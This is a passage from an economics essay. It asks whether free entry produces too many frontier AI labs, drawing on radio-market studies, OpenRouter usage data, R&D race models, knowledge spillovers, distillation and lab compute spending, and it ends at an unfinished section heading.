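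Cities where radio is popular will have both more stations and more listeners, which could make stations seem better at attracting new listeners than they are. Berry and Waldfogel therefore used each city's population to predict its number of stations. They estimated σ at about 0.8. If 13% of a city is listening and the number of stations doubles, that value implies that listening rises to just under 15%. If σ were zero, it would rise to 23%. In the raw data, too, cities with 45 stations had only slightly more listening than cities with 15, perhaps 16% of people instead of 14%, as Glenn Ellison explained in a lecture at MIT.

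Berry and Waldfogel next estimated how far the price of reaching a listener falls as total listening rises. They used this to calculate what a station would earn in each city for any number of competitors. They did not observe fixed costs, but free entry let them infer a range. If a city has 20 stations, the cost of running one must be low enough for all 20 to survive on what they earn now, but higher than what each would earn if a 21st entered. They could then calculate the surplus for every possible number of stations and find the number that gave the most.

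The best number of stations across the 135 cities was 649, about a quarter of the actual 2,509. With that many, fixed costs would have fallen from roughly $5 billion to $1 billion, and the share of people listening from 12.9% to 9.3%. The estimated loss from free entry was 45% of the industry's revenue, compared with 40% in the 1996 working paper. Ellison noted that, by this measure, a monopolist who owned every station in a city would do almost as well as the planner.

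More than a quarter of listening would disappear, though, and the calculation doesn't count that loss. Berry and Waldfogel calculated that the existing number of stations would be right if listeners valued radio at about three times what advertisers paid to reach them. Advertisers paid 4.5 cents per listener per hour, so the finding would reverse if listeners valued an hour of radio at more than about 13.5 cents. Ellison reasonably called this value "really kind of small".

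Ellison also objected that the model could not have found anything except excess entry. It treats every listener as the same product sold to advertisers, so the theorem for identical products guarantees that result regardless of the data. The estimates determine only the size of the excess. The model leaves out the gain that an advertiser of concert tickets presumably gets from a station whose audience likes concerts. It also assumes that all stations cost the same to run, though many of the small ones that a planner would close may cost very little.

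*Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets* (Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, 2016) answered part of this by letting stations differ. It used 2001 data on 163 markets, sorted stations into formats such as country, rock and news, and allowed for two levels of quality in the mainstream and news formats. The planner still closed 50% to 60% of the stations in most formats. For example, the average city had about two country stations, and the planner would have kept one. So there were roughly twice as many stations as there should have been, instead of four times as many. The main reason for the change seems to be that σ fell from 0.9 to between 0.5 and 0.6 once a rock station was no longer treated as a perfect substitute for a religious one, although the two models differ in other ways too. The newer data did not cause the change, because running the old model on them again showed a surplus of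 about 74% of stations.

They also tried to account for the value of radio to listeners. Closing the surplus stations would save stations and advertisers $1.8 billion a year but lose about 6 million listeners, who would each need to value a year of radio at $299 or more to offset the savings. Berry and colleagues took the price of a basic satellite radio subscription, about $174, as an upper limit on what ordinary radio is worth. That limit is doubtful, since people deciding whether to buy satellite radio already have ordinary radio for free. But the listeners who would stop listening are probably the ones who value radio least. Berry and colleagues also could not model adding a format that a city lacked altogether, which is where too little variety would be most likely to show up.

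Allowing for differences between stations halved the estimated excess, and counting a modest benefit to listeners could eliminate it. Product differences and benefits to users matter for AI too. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for labs, but there is some evidence on how often their models take one another's customers.

### When a new model comes out

Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface and switch between them easily. It publishes how many tokens each model processes every day. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, used these figures to see what happened to the usage of existing models after three releases in early 2025. If a new model takes customers from a rival, the rival's usage should drop as the new model's rises.

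When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell at once, while usage of models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta didn't obviously change. So Anthropic mostly replaced its own product, which isn't the kind of business stealing that matters for entry. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, soon overtook the models Fradkin compared it with, yet none of them visibly lost usage. He concluded that it might have greatly expanded the market. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew without a clear loss to others, although developers could at first use only a free version with strict limits. Fradkin presented this as some of the first evidence on diversion ratios for AI models, but the evidence is usage graphs, not calculated ratios.

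*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to more releases and added data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced its predecessor almost token for token, and Claude 4 Sonnet later replaced Claude 3.7 in much the same way. Gemini 2.5 Flash, like the earlier Flash model, had few visible effects on the use of other models. On Azure, the share of customers using the two most popular models fell steeply when OpenAI's GPT-4o arrived in May 2024. Those two models were probably OpenAI's own, since no other company's models were widely used on Azure at the time.

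Grok Code Fast 1 was the release most like an entry, since it took xAI (now SpaceXAI) into cheap coding models in August 2025. Within a week it had a huge share of OpenRouter's tokens. Use of Claude 4 Sonnet, perhaps the leading coding model then, kept growing at its earlier pace, and Demirer and colleagues concluded that Grok had enlarged the market. Elsewhere they describe xAI as gaining market share from Google and Anthropic. Both can be true, because a company's share falls when the market grows around it, even if it loses no customers. The theorem concerns output, so a falling share alone doesn't show business stealing.

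But xAI subsidised the model heavily, and users of Roo Code, a popular coding app, got it free. People who use a model for free may value it at less than the cost of the computing they use. The extra tokens can then lower total surplus, even if no rival loses anything. The result is also weak evidence of how many customers would have stayed, or where they would have come from, if the price had covered xAI's costs.

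A bigger difficulty is that the market was growing fast. Usage on OpenRouter rose from about 50 billion tokens a day to over 250 billion in the three months that Fradkin studied. At that pace, it grows by more than 40% in 20 days, roughly the period that these graphs cover after each release. If a rival would otherwise have grown with the market, it could lose 30% of that usage to a newcomer and its usage would still look flat. This is a serious problem for releases such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, after which DeepSeek's and Claude's usage levelled off. It is less of a problem for Grok's release, since Claude's usage kept growing as before.

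The growth extends beyond one marketplace. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that American firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. In a market growing like this, a lab can take many sales that its rivals would otherwise have made without taking any of their existing sales. The equation counts both kinds of sales. When Mankiw and Whinston write that output per firm falls with entry, they are comparing it with what it would have been with one firm fewer, not with last month's output.

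Twenty days may also be too short, because a developer who has built a product around one model may need months to test another. During 2025, Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share on OpenRouter at some point. The ten models that accounted for 60% of usage in December did not exist in February. Some of that turnover was labs replacing their own models, but Anthropic clearly also lost share to other companies after peaking at about half of all tokens early in the year.

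Finally, Google and Anthropic were already in the market when they released these models. An established lab's customers may adopt its next model without much thought, while a new lab has to persuade people to leave a rival or to start using AI for something new. A new lab might therefore take more business from rivals than an established lab's release does, or it might take none.

### Cheap models and expensive ones

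Open-weight models compete with closed ones, but customers don't seem to treat the two as interchangeable. Demirer and colleagues found open-weight models about 90% cheaper than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Even so, their share of OpenRouter's tokens was only about 25% at the start and end of 2025, though it reached 45% in August. (The paper's introduction gives the share as consistently below 30%, which doesn't fit its later figures.) Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis reported the same price gap in a 2026 version for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Customers may be paying for qualities that benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability, or they may distrust open-weight models because of privacy or reputation.

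Even sellers of the same model don't compete as fiercely as the bakers with identical loaves. Any company with enough chips can host an open-weight model, and some models have more than 20 hosts. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when one host raises its price by 10%, it loses about 11% of its tokens. Under Bertrand competition it would lose all of them. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, and the estimate covers only how customers respond within days. Developers can also let OpenRouter's software choose a host, and the estimate includes those choices. It doesn't measure how many customers would leave Anthropic for OpenAI if Anthropic raised its prices, because only open-weight models have enough hosts for this calculation.

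In a New York University student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) tried to estimate competition between companies. Prices of individual models barely changed over his 27 weeks of data, so he combined each company's models into flagship, balanced and value tiers. This gave him 20 products whose average prices changed more. He then used the same kind of demand model as the radio studies, with open-weight products in one group and proprietary products in the other.

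Lisk found that substitution was about 15 times stronger within the open-weight and closed groups than between them (95% confidence interval 10 to 49). If a leading product's price rises by 10%, usage of another product in the same group rises by about 1.3% on average, and usage of one in the other group rises by less than 0.1%. A new entrant would therefore take business mainly from developers in its own group.

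Lisk's average estimates imply diversion ratios, though he doesn't report them. If a price rise made a typical proprietary product lose 100 tokens, about 84 would go to other proprietary products, 3 would go to open-weight ones and 13 would leave the marketplace. Some of the 84 would go to the same company's products in other groups. Even so, this suggests much more business stealing among closed labs than the graphs of new releases do. If a new closed lab took 80% of its sales from rivals and had a 40% margin, it would be excessive under straight-line demand but still worth having under Spence's function.

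These figures depend heavily on Lisk's assumption that the whole market, including people who aren't on OpenRouter, is twice the size of what he observed. When he tried one and a half times instead, the contrast between the groups hardly changed, but at three times the model gave impossible results. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI usage, according to Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026). The relevant market might be smaller than worldwide usage if most people would never consider buying through a marketplace, but nobody knows by how much. The model also assumes that customers who leave one proprietary product spread themselves over the others according to size, so it could not show, for instance, whether nearly everyone who leaves one Claude model chooses another Claude model.

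I trust the gap between open-weight and closed models more than the exact ratio, because the price difference is consistent with it. How much business closed labs take from one another remains uncertain.

### Are models becoming interchangeable?

If models became interchangeable, the theorem for identical products would apply. Open-weight models gained substantial share on OpenRouter in 2026. Park (2026), reporting a CNBC investigation, wrote that Chinese models had handled at least 30% of companies' tokens there every week since early February, peaking at 46%. Their share was 4.5% in the first half of 2025. Most of these models are open-weight, and they cost 60% to 90% less than the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

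Token counts exaggerate the change, however, because the business-stealing loss depends on the margin that rivals lose, in dollars. If Chinese models cost 90% less than the rest, 46% of tokens comes to only about 8% of spending. Figures from Vercel, whose gateway also gives developers access to many models, show a similar gap between tokens and spending. DeepSeek processed the most tokens there in July 2026, but Anthropic still received more than half of the spending, according to The State of AI. Anthropic's share had slipped only slightly over the previous month, and the newsletter attributed most of that to Anthropic's price increases rather than to customers leaving. A lab selling a commodity could hardly raise its prices and keep most of its customers.

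The same article describes how cheap models could take business later. A company uses an expensive model to find out whether AI can do a job, then moves the job to a cheap open-weight model once it works. If this is right, a closed lab keeps its revenue only as long as customers keep finding new and harder jobs. The cheap model's developer would take sales from the closed lab, but months after the model's release, too late to show up in a 20-day graph.

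Fradkin found that popular apps use a mixture of models, which suggests that different models suit different jobs. But the mixture may instead arise because an app has many users, each with a single favourite. Demirer and colleagues tracked individual firms on Azure and found that slightly more than half used only one model in a given month. Most of the others gave over 90% of their usage to one model, apparently while trying out alternatives. Azure offered few popular models from companies other than OpenAI, so its customers had less reason than most to mix models.

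No model was best for every kind of work. Late in 2025, Google's models led in just over half of OpenRouter's dozen categories, while xAI's had displaced Anthropic's in programming. Usage was more concentrated within most categories than across the whole marketplace, and in translation one or two companies handled nearly all of it. This looks like specialisation, which supports a real variety effect, but a customer with a particular job may also have fewer serious suppliers than there are labs.

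Customer loyalty is imperfect evidence that models differ in ways customers value. In April 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60% on a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 73%, yet developers continued to use Claude more. Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark didn't measure, but Fradkin pointed out that branding, or coding tools built to work well with Claude, could also have kept developers using it. If so, they stayed because switching was troublesome, and having both models to choose from added less to their welfare than their loyalty suggests.

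Ellison's lecture gives mayonnaise as an example of this. People reportedly struggle to tell the brands apart in blind tastings, yet Kraft sells 65% to 70% of the mayonnaise in Denver and only 25% in Los Angeles, where Unilever leads. Such differences can last for decades and seem to depend on which brand reached a city first. An economist who saw only the sales figures might conclude that the two products were very different.

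None of these data cover people who use ChatGPT or another chatbot through its own app. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, and programming accounts for nearly half of its tokens. Like radio listeners, people who use a free chatbot may benefit a great deal without paying anything. Revenue wouldn't measure their gain from having another chatbot to choose from. That gain could be large if the new chatbot does something the others can't, or close to zero if they were just as happy with the one they had.

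Price wars would be another sign that models had become interchangeable, but so far they have mostly been between hosts of open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by usage, the price of an open-weight model changed in 10.5% of weeks, compared with 0.9% for closed models. A closed lab usually keeps a model at its launch price and then releases a better one at about the same price, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then Claude 4 Sonnet. The cost of matching GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price customers paid per token stayed fairly steady in 2025 because they kept moving to better models. Closed labs therefore compete for customers mainly through research, and a lab that stops improving its models can lose its customers even if no rival cuts prices.

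## Entry into a research race

A lab that pays for a year of experiments gets only a chance of finding a better model, and a rival may find it first. Closed labs compete mainly by improving their models, so whether there are too many labs depends largely on how much each one adds to the search for better models.

### Racing for one discovery

Suppose a lab working alone would need 12 months on average to make some discovery, with the same chance of success in every month. If two such labs work independently, the first success comes after 6 months on average. With three labs it takes 4 months, and with four it takes 3. The fourth lab therefore brings the discovery forward by one month on average. But it has a one-in-four chance of being first and collecting the whole reward, and all of that chance is taken from the other three labs, whose chances each fall from a third to a quarter.

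Loury (1979) built a model of this kind of race in *Market Structure and Innovation*. Each of n identical firms decides once, at the start, how much to spend on research. Spending x buys a success rate h(x), so that a firm with a rate of 0.1 a year needs ten years on average. The first firm to succeed collects V a year forever, which is worth V/r at an interest rate of r, and the others get nothing. If the rivals' success rates add up to a, the firm's expected profit is

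(V/r) × h(x)/(a + h(x) + r) − x

When the interest rate r is close to zero, the fraction is the firm's share of the total success rate, like its share of the tickets in a lottery. A higher interest rate makes the fraction smaller because the firm has to wait for the prize.

In this model, each firm spends less as the number of firms grows, though the first success still comes sooner on average. Loury identified two kinds of waste. Each firm spends more than is best for society, however many firms there are, because it ignores the damage to its rivals' chances, and too many firms enter. If small research efforts achieve very little, as seems true of frontier AI, entry stops once expected profit reaches zero. If the first dollar of research is the most productive, a small enough effort always makes a profit and firms never stop entering.

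In a reply called *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) changed when firms pay. Their firms pay a fixed cost F to enter and then x a year until somebody wins. If V now stands for the full value of the prize on the day of the discovery, expected profit is

(V h(x) − x)/(a + h(x) + r) − F

If firms pay for research as they go, each spends more per year when it has more rivals. The race will probably end sooner, so a firm expects to pay the higher bills for less time and is more likely to lose if it goes slowly. AI labs have both kinds of cost. They sign computing contracts years ahead, as in Loury's model, but can cut experiments and hiring within months. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether a new lab leads the others to do more research or less. Overspending and excess entry occur in both versions of the model.

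In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) separated competition to sell existing products from competition to discover new ones. Competition in existing products reduces innovation compared with monopoly, while competition in research increases it, possibly beyond the social optimum. Firms may also do research too fast and take too few risks. Rushed research costs more because firms try several things at once instead of learning from one result before paying for the next attempt. (Rushing may also leave less time for safety testing.) Dasgupta and Stiglitz also found that a monopolist sometimes gains by making a discovery before a potential rival can. A lab with no current rivals could therefore still rush its research if it feared an entrant.

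### An illustration with nine labs

The following numbers are invented to show how large the excess can be. A discovery is worth 100, and we assume for now that the winner collects all of it. Entering the race costs 10. Each lab succeeds with probability one half, independently of the others, and if several succeed, each of those is equally likely to be first.

With n labs, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. The nth lab therefore adds 100 × 0.5ⁿ to the expected value of the search. But each lab expects to win an equal share of the total, 100(1 − 0.5ⁿ)/n.

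| Labs | Expected value of the search | Added by the last lab | Expected winnings per lab | Value minus entry costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 75.0 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 55.0 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 29.2 | 57.5 |
| 4 | 93.8 | 6.3 | 23.4 | 53.8 |
| 5 | 96.9 | 3.1 | 19.4 | 46.9 |
| 9 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 11.1 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 9.99 | −0.1 |

The third lab adds 12.5 and costs 10, while the fourth adds only 6.25, so three labs are best for society. Nine enter, because the ninth still expects to win 11.1, which is more than its cost. The last six labs spend 60 to raise the chance of success from 87.5% to 99.8%, and society loses most of the discovery's net value. As with the second bakery, an entrant receives the average value per lab, which is much more than its entry adds for society.

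Harder problems justify more labs. If each lab has a one-in-five chance of success, four labs would be best, but eight enter. The excess is smaller than for an easier problem because the first few labs are much more likely to all fail.

Discoveries also benefit people who never pay the discoverer. If society gains 400 while the winner still collects 100, the best number of labs rises to five. Nine still enter, but the loss is now about 8% of the net benefit five labs would produce, compared with 83% in the earlier case. Quadrupling the benefit adds only two labs to the best number because each lab contributes half as much as the one before it. The ninth lab would be worth its cost only if society gained more than 51 times the prize.

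All of this assumes that the labs' chances of success are independent. If every lab tries the same approach, they all succeed or all fail, and only the first lab adds anything. If the winner collects the whole benefit, each of n labs expects 50/n, so five enter. Together they spend 50 on a search worth 50, and society gains nothing. Fewer labs enter than in the independent case, but they waste more.

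Parallel research is a form of insurance, and its value depends on how much the labs' methods differ. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) wrote that "parallelism need not imply waste". They noted that the insurance can be even better when only one method works and nobody knows which. If there are only two candidate methods and each of two labs tries a different one, one lab is certain to succeed.

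But the market gives labs too little reason to try different approaches. If two labs in the race above use the same approach, the search is worth 50 and each expects 25. If one switches to an independent approach, the search is worth 75 and each expects 37.5. The lab that switches gains 12.5, and its rival also gains 12.5 because the two are less likely to both succeed. The lab would therefore refuse to pay 15 for a different approach that is worth 25 to society. Dasgupta and Maskin proved a general version of this result for two research teams, under conditions on how projects' results are related. They assumed that the winner collects the whole social benefit, so the bias exists even when nobody benefits from a discovery without paying for it.

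Dasgupta and Maskin also concluded that rivals take too much risk, whereas Dasgupta and Stiglitz warned of too little risk-taking. Their models differ, and neither result holds everywhere. Dasgupta and Maskin compared projects with the same average quality but different spreads. A team that wins with a brilliant result collects its full value, but society gains only the improvement over the runner-up's result. By their reasoning, competing labs might crowd into similar research and still choose the riskier version of it.

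### Who else gains from a discovery

Frontier AI labs have to win again every few months, unlike firms in a patent race with one prize. In *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992), Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt studied an endless series of discoveries in which each winner drives out the previous product and has a monopoly until somebody improves on it. If the old product earned 100 a year and the new one earns 110, the newcomer counts the whole 110 when deciding how much research to do. But the industry's profits rise by only 10, because the other 100 is business stolen from the previous winner.

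Two other effects can lead to too little research. The newcomer's profit ends with the next discovery, but the improvement lasts because later researchers build on it. Buyers also get some value that the monopolist can't charge for. Aghion and Howitt showed that an economy can do too much research or too little, and that business stealing is most likely to dominate when each improvement is small.

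In the basic model of creative destruction, the current monopolist does no research, because a discovery would destroy its own profits, and outsiders make every advance. Leading AI labs, however, often replace their own AI models, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The business-stealing effect therefore applies only to the customers a lab wins from other labs, who may be a minority of its new AI model's users.

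*Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 2000) models four forces that affect how much research a growing economy does. Inventors don't collect the full value of what they make, and their findings help later researchers for free. Both lead to too little research. Inventors also take profits from existing firms and duplicate one another's work, which leads to too much. Using realistic values for each force, Jones and Williams found that the economy typically does too little research. It did too much only when duplication was strong and interest rates were also high. *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (Jones and Williams, 1998) had conservatively estimated that the best level of research spending was at least two to four times the actual level.

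Those figures are for whole economies. To separate spillovers from stolen sales, economists need firms that share technology but not customers, and firms that share customers but not technology. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen found both kinds among American companies from 1981 to 2001, in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013). They used patents to measure how close each pair of firms was in technology, and sales by industry to measure how closely they competed. For example, IBM, Apple, Intel and Motorola all did similar research, but IBM and Apple competed in personal computers, while Intel and Motorola competed in chips.

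Bloom and colleagues found that when a firm spends more on research, firms with similar technology gain from spillovers, while firms with similar products lose market value through business stealing. Promising new technology could have led many firms to spend more and prosper at the same time, so they also isolated the effect of research spending by using changes in federal and state tax breaks, which altered the cost of research for unrelated reasons. Spillovers were much larger than business stealing. A dollar of additional research returned about 21 cents a year to the firm that spent it and about 55 cents to society, not counting sales that moved between firms.

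Like IBM and Apple, AI labs work on similar technology and sell similar products. Their research should therefore produce large spillovers and a good deal of business stealing, but an average over hundreds of companies doesn't show which is larger for them. Bloom and colleagues also found that small firms' research benefited society less, because those firms tended to work in technical niches where few others could use the results.

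Even if AI research has large benefits that labs aren't paid for, that doesn't show there are too few labs. These estimates measure what happens when firms spend more on research, whereas a new lab also has to learn much of what the others already know. An industry can therefore do too little research and still have too many labs. In the illustration, nine labs entered when five would have been best, even when society gained four times the prize. The argument for more labs is stronger if a new one would try something the others have neglected, or if existing labs could not use the same money as well.

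### How findings travel between labs

Other labs get this unpaid benefit only if they learn what the discoverer found, though sometimes they only have to learn that a thing is possible. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor which estimated that, by the end of 1947, perhaps 25 organisations could have made one if they had known it could be done. OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), had a similar effect. Several labs produced their own within months, some with several times less training computation, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, though little about it was public.

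Findings also spread when researchers gossip or leave a leading lab for a smaller one, as when OpenAI staff joined Mistral. Labs of every size can learn from published research and open weights. Leading labs still read academic papers and can study the methods of DeepSeek and other open developers, so Epoch AI doubts that copying methods helps poorer labs much more than richer ones.

Copying from a rival's model is more one-sided. In this practice, often called distillation, a developer sends a leading model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way. About 4 billion tokens from DeepSeek's R1 model were enough to pass on much of its reasoning ability. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can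 give a lab similar general ability with several times less computing.

Copying a model has limits. Much smaller copies retain much less of the original's ability. On a test of competition mathematics, R1 scored 79.8%, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Copies can also do well on benchmarks but worse elsewhere. Strong reasoning seems to require a model to learn from its own trial and error, so a lab that copies still has to build the tasks and do that training itself.

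A leading lab can try to stop the copying. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (roughly, "After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"), an opinion piece by She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026), describes what happened after American agencies and labs began a campaign against distillation. Chinese developers released only smaller, faster models for a while, and some observers took this as proof that they had depended on copying. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. She Zongming treats the release as a counterexample, which is a fair reply to the claim that Chinese models improve only by copying. But Moonshot could have trained on answers collected earlier, or the new defences may not work well, so one release is weak evidence about how much copying helps.

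Followers also spend heavily on research. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, yet those two spent much more on experiments than on final training runs. Published methods rarely include everything needed to make them work at scale. Even if a follower understood a new model on the day of its release, training its own version might take three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Epoch AI concludes that labs with a tenth of the computing probably can't make up the whole difference, though it doesn't rule out that they could.

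Knowledge is therefore easier to get than the equipment needed to use it. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj similarly argued that patents and secrecy are unlikely to keep rivals out of generative AI for long, but that control of computing, private data and the means of serving customers will keep them out. They predicted a few dominant model-makers, with most newcomers building applications on top. If they are right, copying reduces a leader's reward less than the speed of copying suggests.

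### About three months behind

Open-weight models give the clearest public measure of how long a lead lasts. Raschka found that when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open model had beaten that score, so the gap had grown to about three months. Most earlier flagship open-weight models were two to six months behind at release, including DeepSeek's R1 at 130 days.

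Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even by accident, so the longer figure may be closer to what customers experience. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a range of 6 to 18 months for the whole period.

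The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind in July 2024, matching a model from mid-May, presumably OpenAI's GPT-4o. The research firm SemiAnalysis used different tests and found that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

These gaps are an inexact measure of how long a finding takes to spread from one lab to another. Moonshot may have reached the same score through its own discoveries. A leading lab may also have had its model for months before releasing it, as Raschka points out, in which case the follower is further behind than the release dates suggest. A lab's sales, however, depend on the release dates, because customers can't buy an unreleased model.

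### What copying does to the number of labs

Fast copying spreads the benefit of a discovery. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It scored 55 on one widely used index, where no model scored higher than Opus 5.5's 58. It became available through Moonshot's API on 23 October, 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1 came out. Buyers who can wait a couple of months therefore get much of the ability for less, and researchers elsewhere can build on the published weights.

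The same copying shrinks the reward that attracts labs to the race. In the illustration where society gains 400, five labs are best, and the number that enter depends on how much the winner can keep:

| Winner's reward | Labs that enter | Best number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 5 |
| 60 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 3 | 5 |
| Below 20 | 0 | 5 |

Some copying can therefore correct excess entry, but more can leave society with too few labs or none. If copying costs much less than discovering, labs may also wait for one another to go first, so discoveries come later than they should. The table leaves out the copiers themselves. A pure copier adds nothing to the chance of a discovery, though it may lower prices. Real followers contribute more, since they run their own experiments and DeepSeek, at least, has published methods that others can use.

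The reward in AI doesn't seem to have shrunk enough to deter new labs, since Amazon joined the race only recently. But investors committed much of the money behind today's labs before they knew how quickly an open model would follow each closed one. If a three-month lead over open models turns out to be too short for labs to recover the cost of their research, entry will fall later.

Leads could also grow longer. Companies with the most computing power can run more copies of their best models to speed up their research, and Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap within a few years even if followers keep the same share of computing power. Second place would then be worth much less, and the competition would be closer to Loury's winner-take-all race. The larger prize would give labs reason to spend more.

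## How much training and research is duplicated

When two labs run the same experiment, society pays twice for the same result. Company accounts give a fair idea of how much labs spend on research, but it is much harder to judge how often they repeat one another's work, because they keep most of their experiments secret. Any estimate of the waste therefore rests partly on guesswork.

### Research and serving

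Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's spending on cloud computing at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The company has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion in 2025. It spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than half of it in the third quarter, according to figures from the research firm Sacra.

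Part of this money pays for serving customers, which isn't a fixed cost, so it has to be subtracted before estimating how much research is duplicated. *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026) describes audited accounts that put OpenAI's research and development at $19.2 billion in 2025, including salaries. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, a major supplier, are a better guide to its spending on computing. *OpenAI, adding it up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, gives $10.6 billion for research and $6.05 billion for cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of serving customers. Research therefore took about 64% of the two combined, somewhat more than the even split that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's computing in 2025. Neither figure is exact, since OpenAI rents from other companies too.

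Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of it went on research and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), so the computing needed to serve each dollar of sales cost less than 19 cents. Anthropic therefore loses over 80 cents of margin on each dollar of sales that a rival takes, up from 40 cents in 2025, before subtracting the cut that cloud companies keep when they sell Claude.

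Computing used for research is getting harder to separate from computing used to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at what customers would pay, has recently doubled about every month. Chips do the same work whether a request comes from a researcher or a customer, but the cost of the researcher's request belongs to research.

Google, Meta and SpaceX don't publish what their labs spend on research computing, but it can be estimated from OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending. In 2025, OpenAI spent $10.6 billion on research computing and Anthropic spent $4.1 billion, which together comes to about $5,000 for each H100 equivalent they had at the end of the year. Applying the same rate to the other three labs gives the following estimates.

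| Lab | Research computing, 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10.6 billion | Payments to Microsoft |
| Google DeepMind | $7.9 billion | Scaled from its chips |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | $5.0 billion | Scaled from its chips |
| Anthropic | $4.1 billion | Press reports |
| SpaceXAI | $3.1 billion | Scaled from its chips |
| Total | $30.7 billion | |

The scaled figures are rough because spending rates differ between labs. OpenAI's was about $6,100 per H100 equivalent and Anthropic's about $3,400, so the other three labs could together have spent anything from $11 billion to $19 billion. Including the smaller Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai would add only about 1% to the total. They spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing in the latest year for which Denain and Wu had usable figures.

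### Final runs and experiments

Denain and Wu estimate that only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, or about 10%, went on the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. Because these shares are so small, outsiders can't estimate duplication well from final runs alone, even though they can see which models each lab releases and work out roughly what each one cost to train.

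The research totals for the two Chinese companies come from documents they filed before listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations each model needed. They divided this number by the speed of the chips, adjusted because chips rarely run at full speed, and multiplied the resulting hours by a rental price. For example, a run of 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, working at a quarter of that speed, takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Both the speed and the price are uncertain, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values. They also matched each period of spending to models released one quarter later, because a lab pays for most of its research months before the release.

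MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run might have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls from 23% to about 12%, which is probably too low because the total still includes the research that went into Hailuo. Z.ai's research total covers only computing it bought from outside, so any work on its own machines would make its share even smaller. All three figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations performed, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

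None of these problems changes the main finding, since even MiniMax's share would have to more than double for final runs to make up most of its spending. If 10% is typical, the final runs of every lab except OpenAI cost about $2 billion in 2025, and at least those runs produced models that differ from one another. The larger question is whether labs repeat each other's experiments. A lab that finds a new training method doesn't work has little reason to publish the result, so its rivals may each pay to test it themselves.

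### How much of the research overlaps

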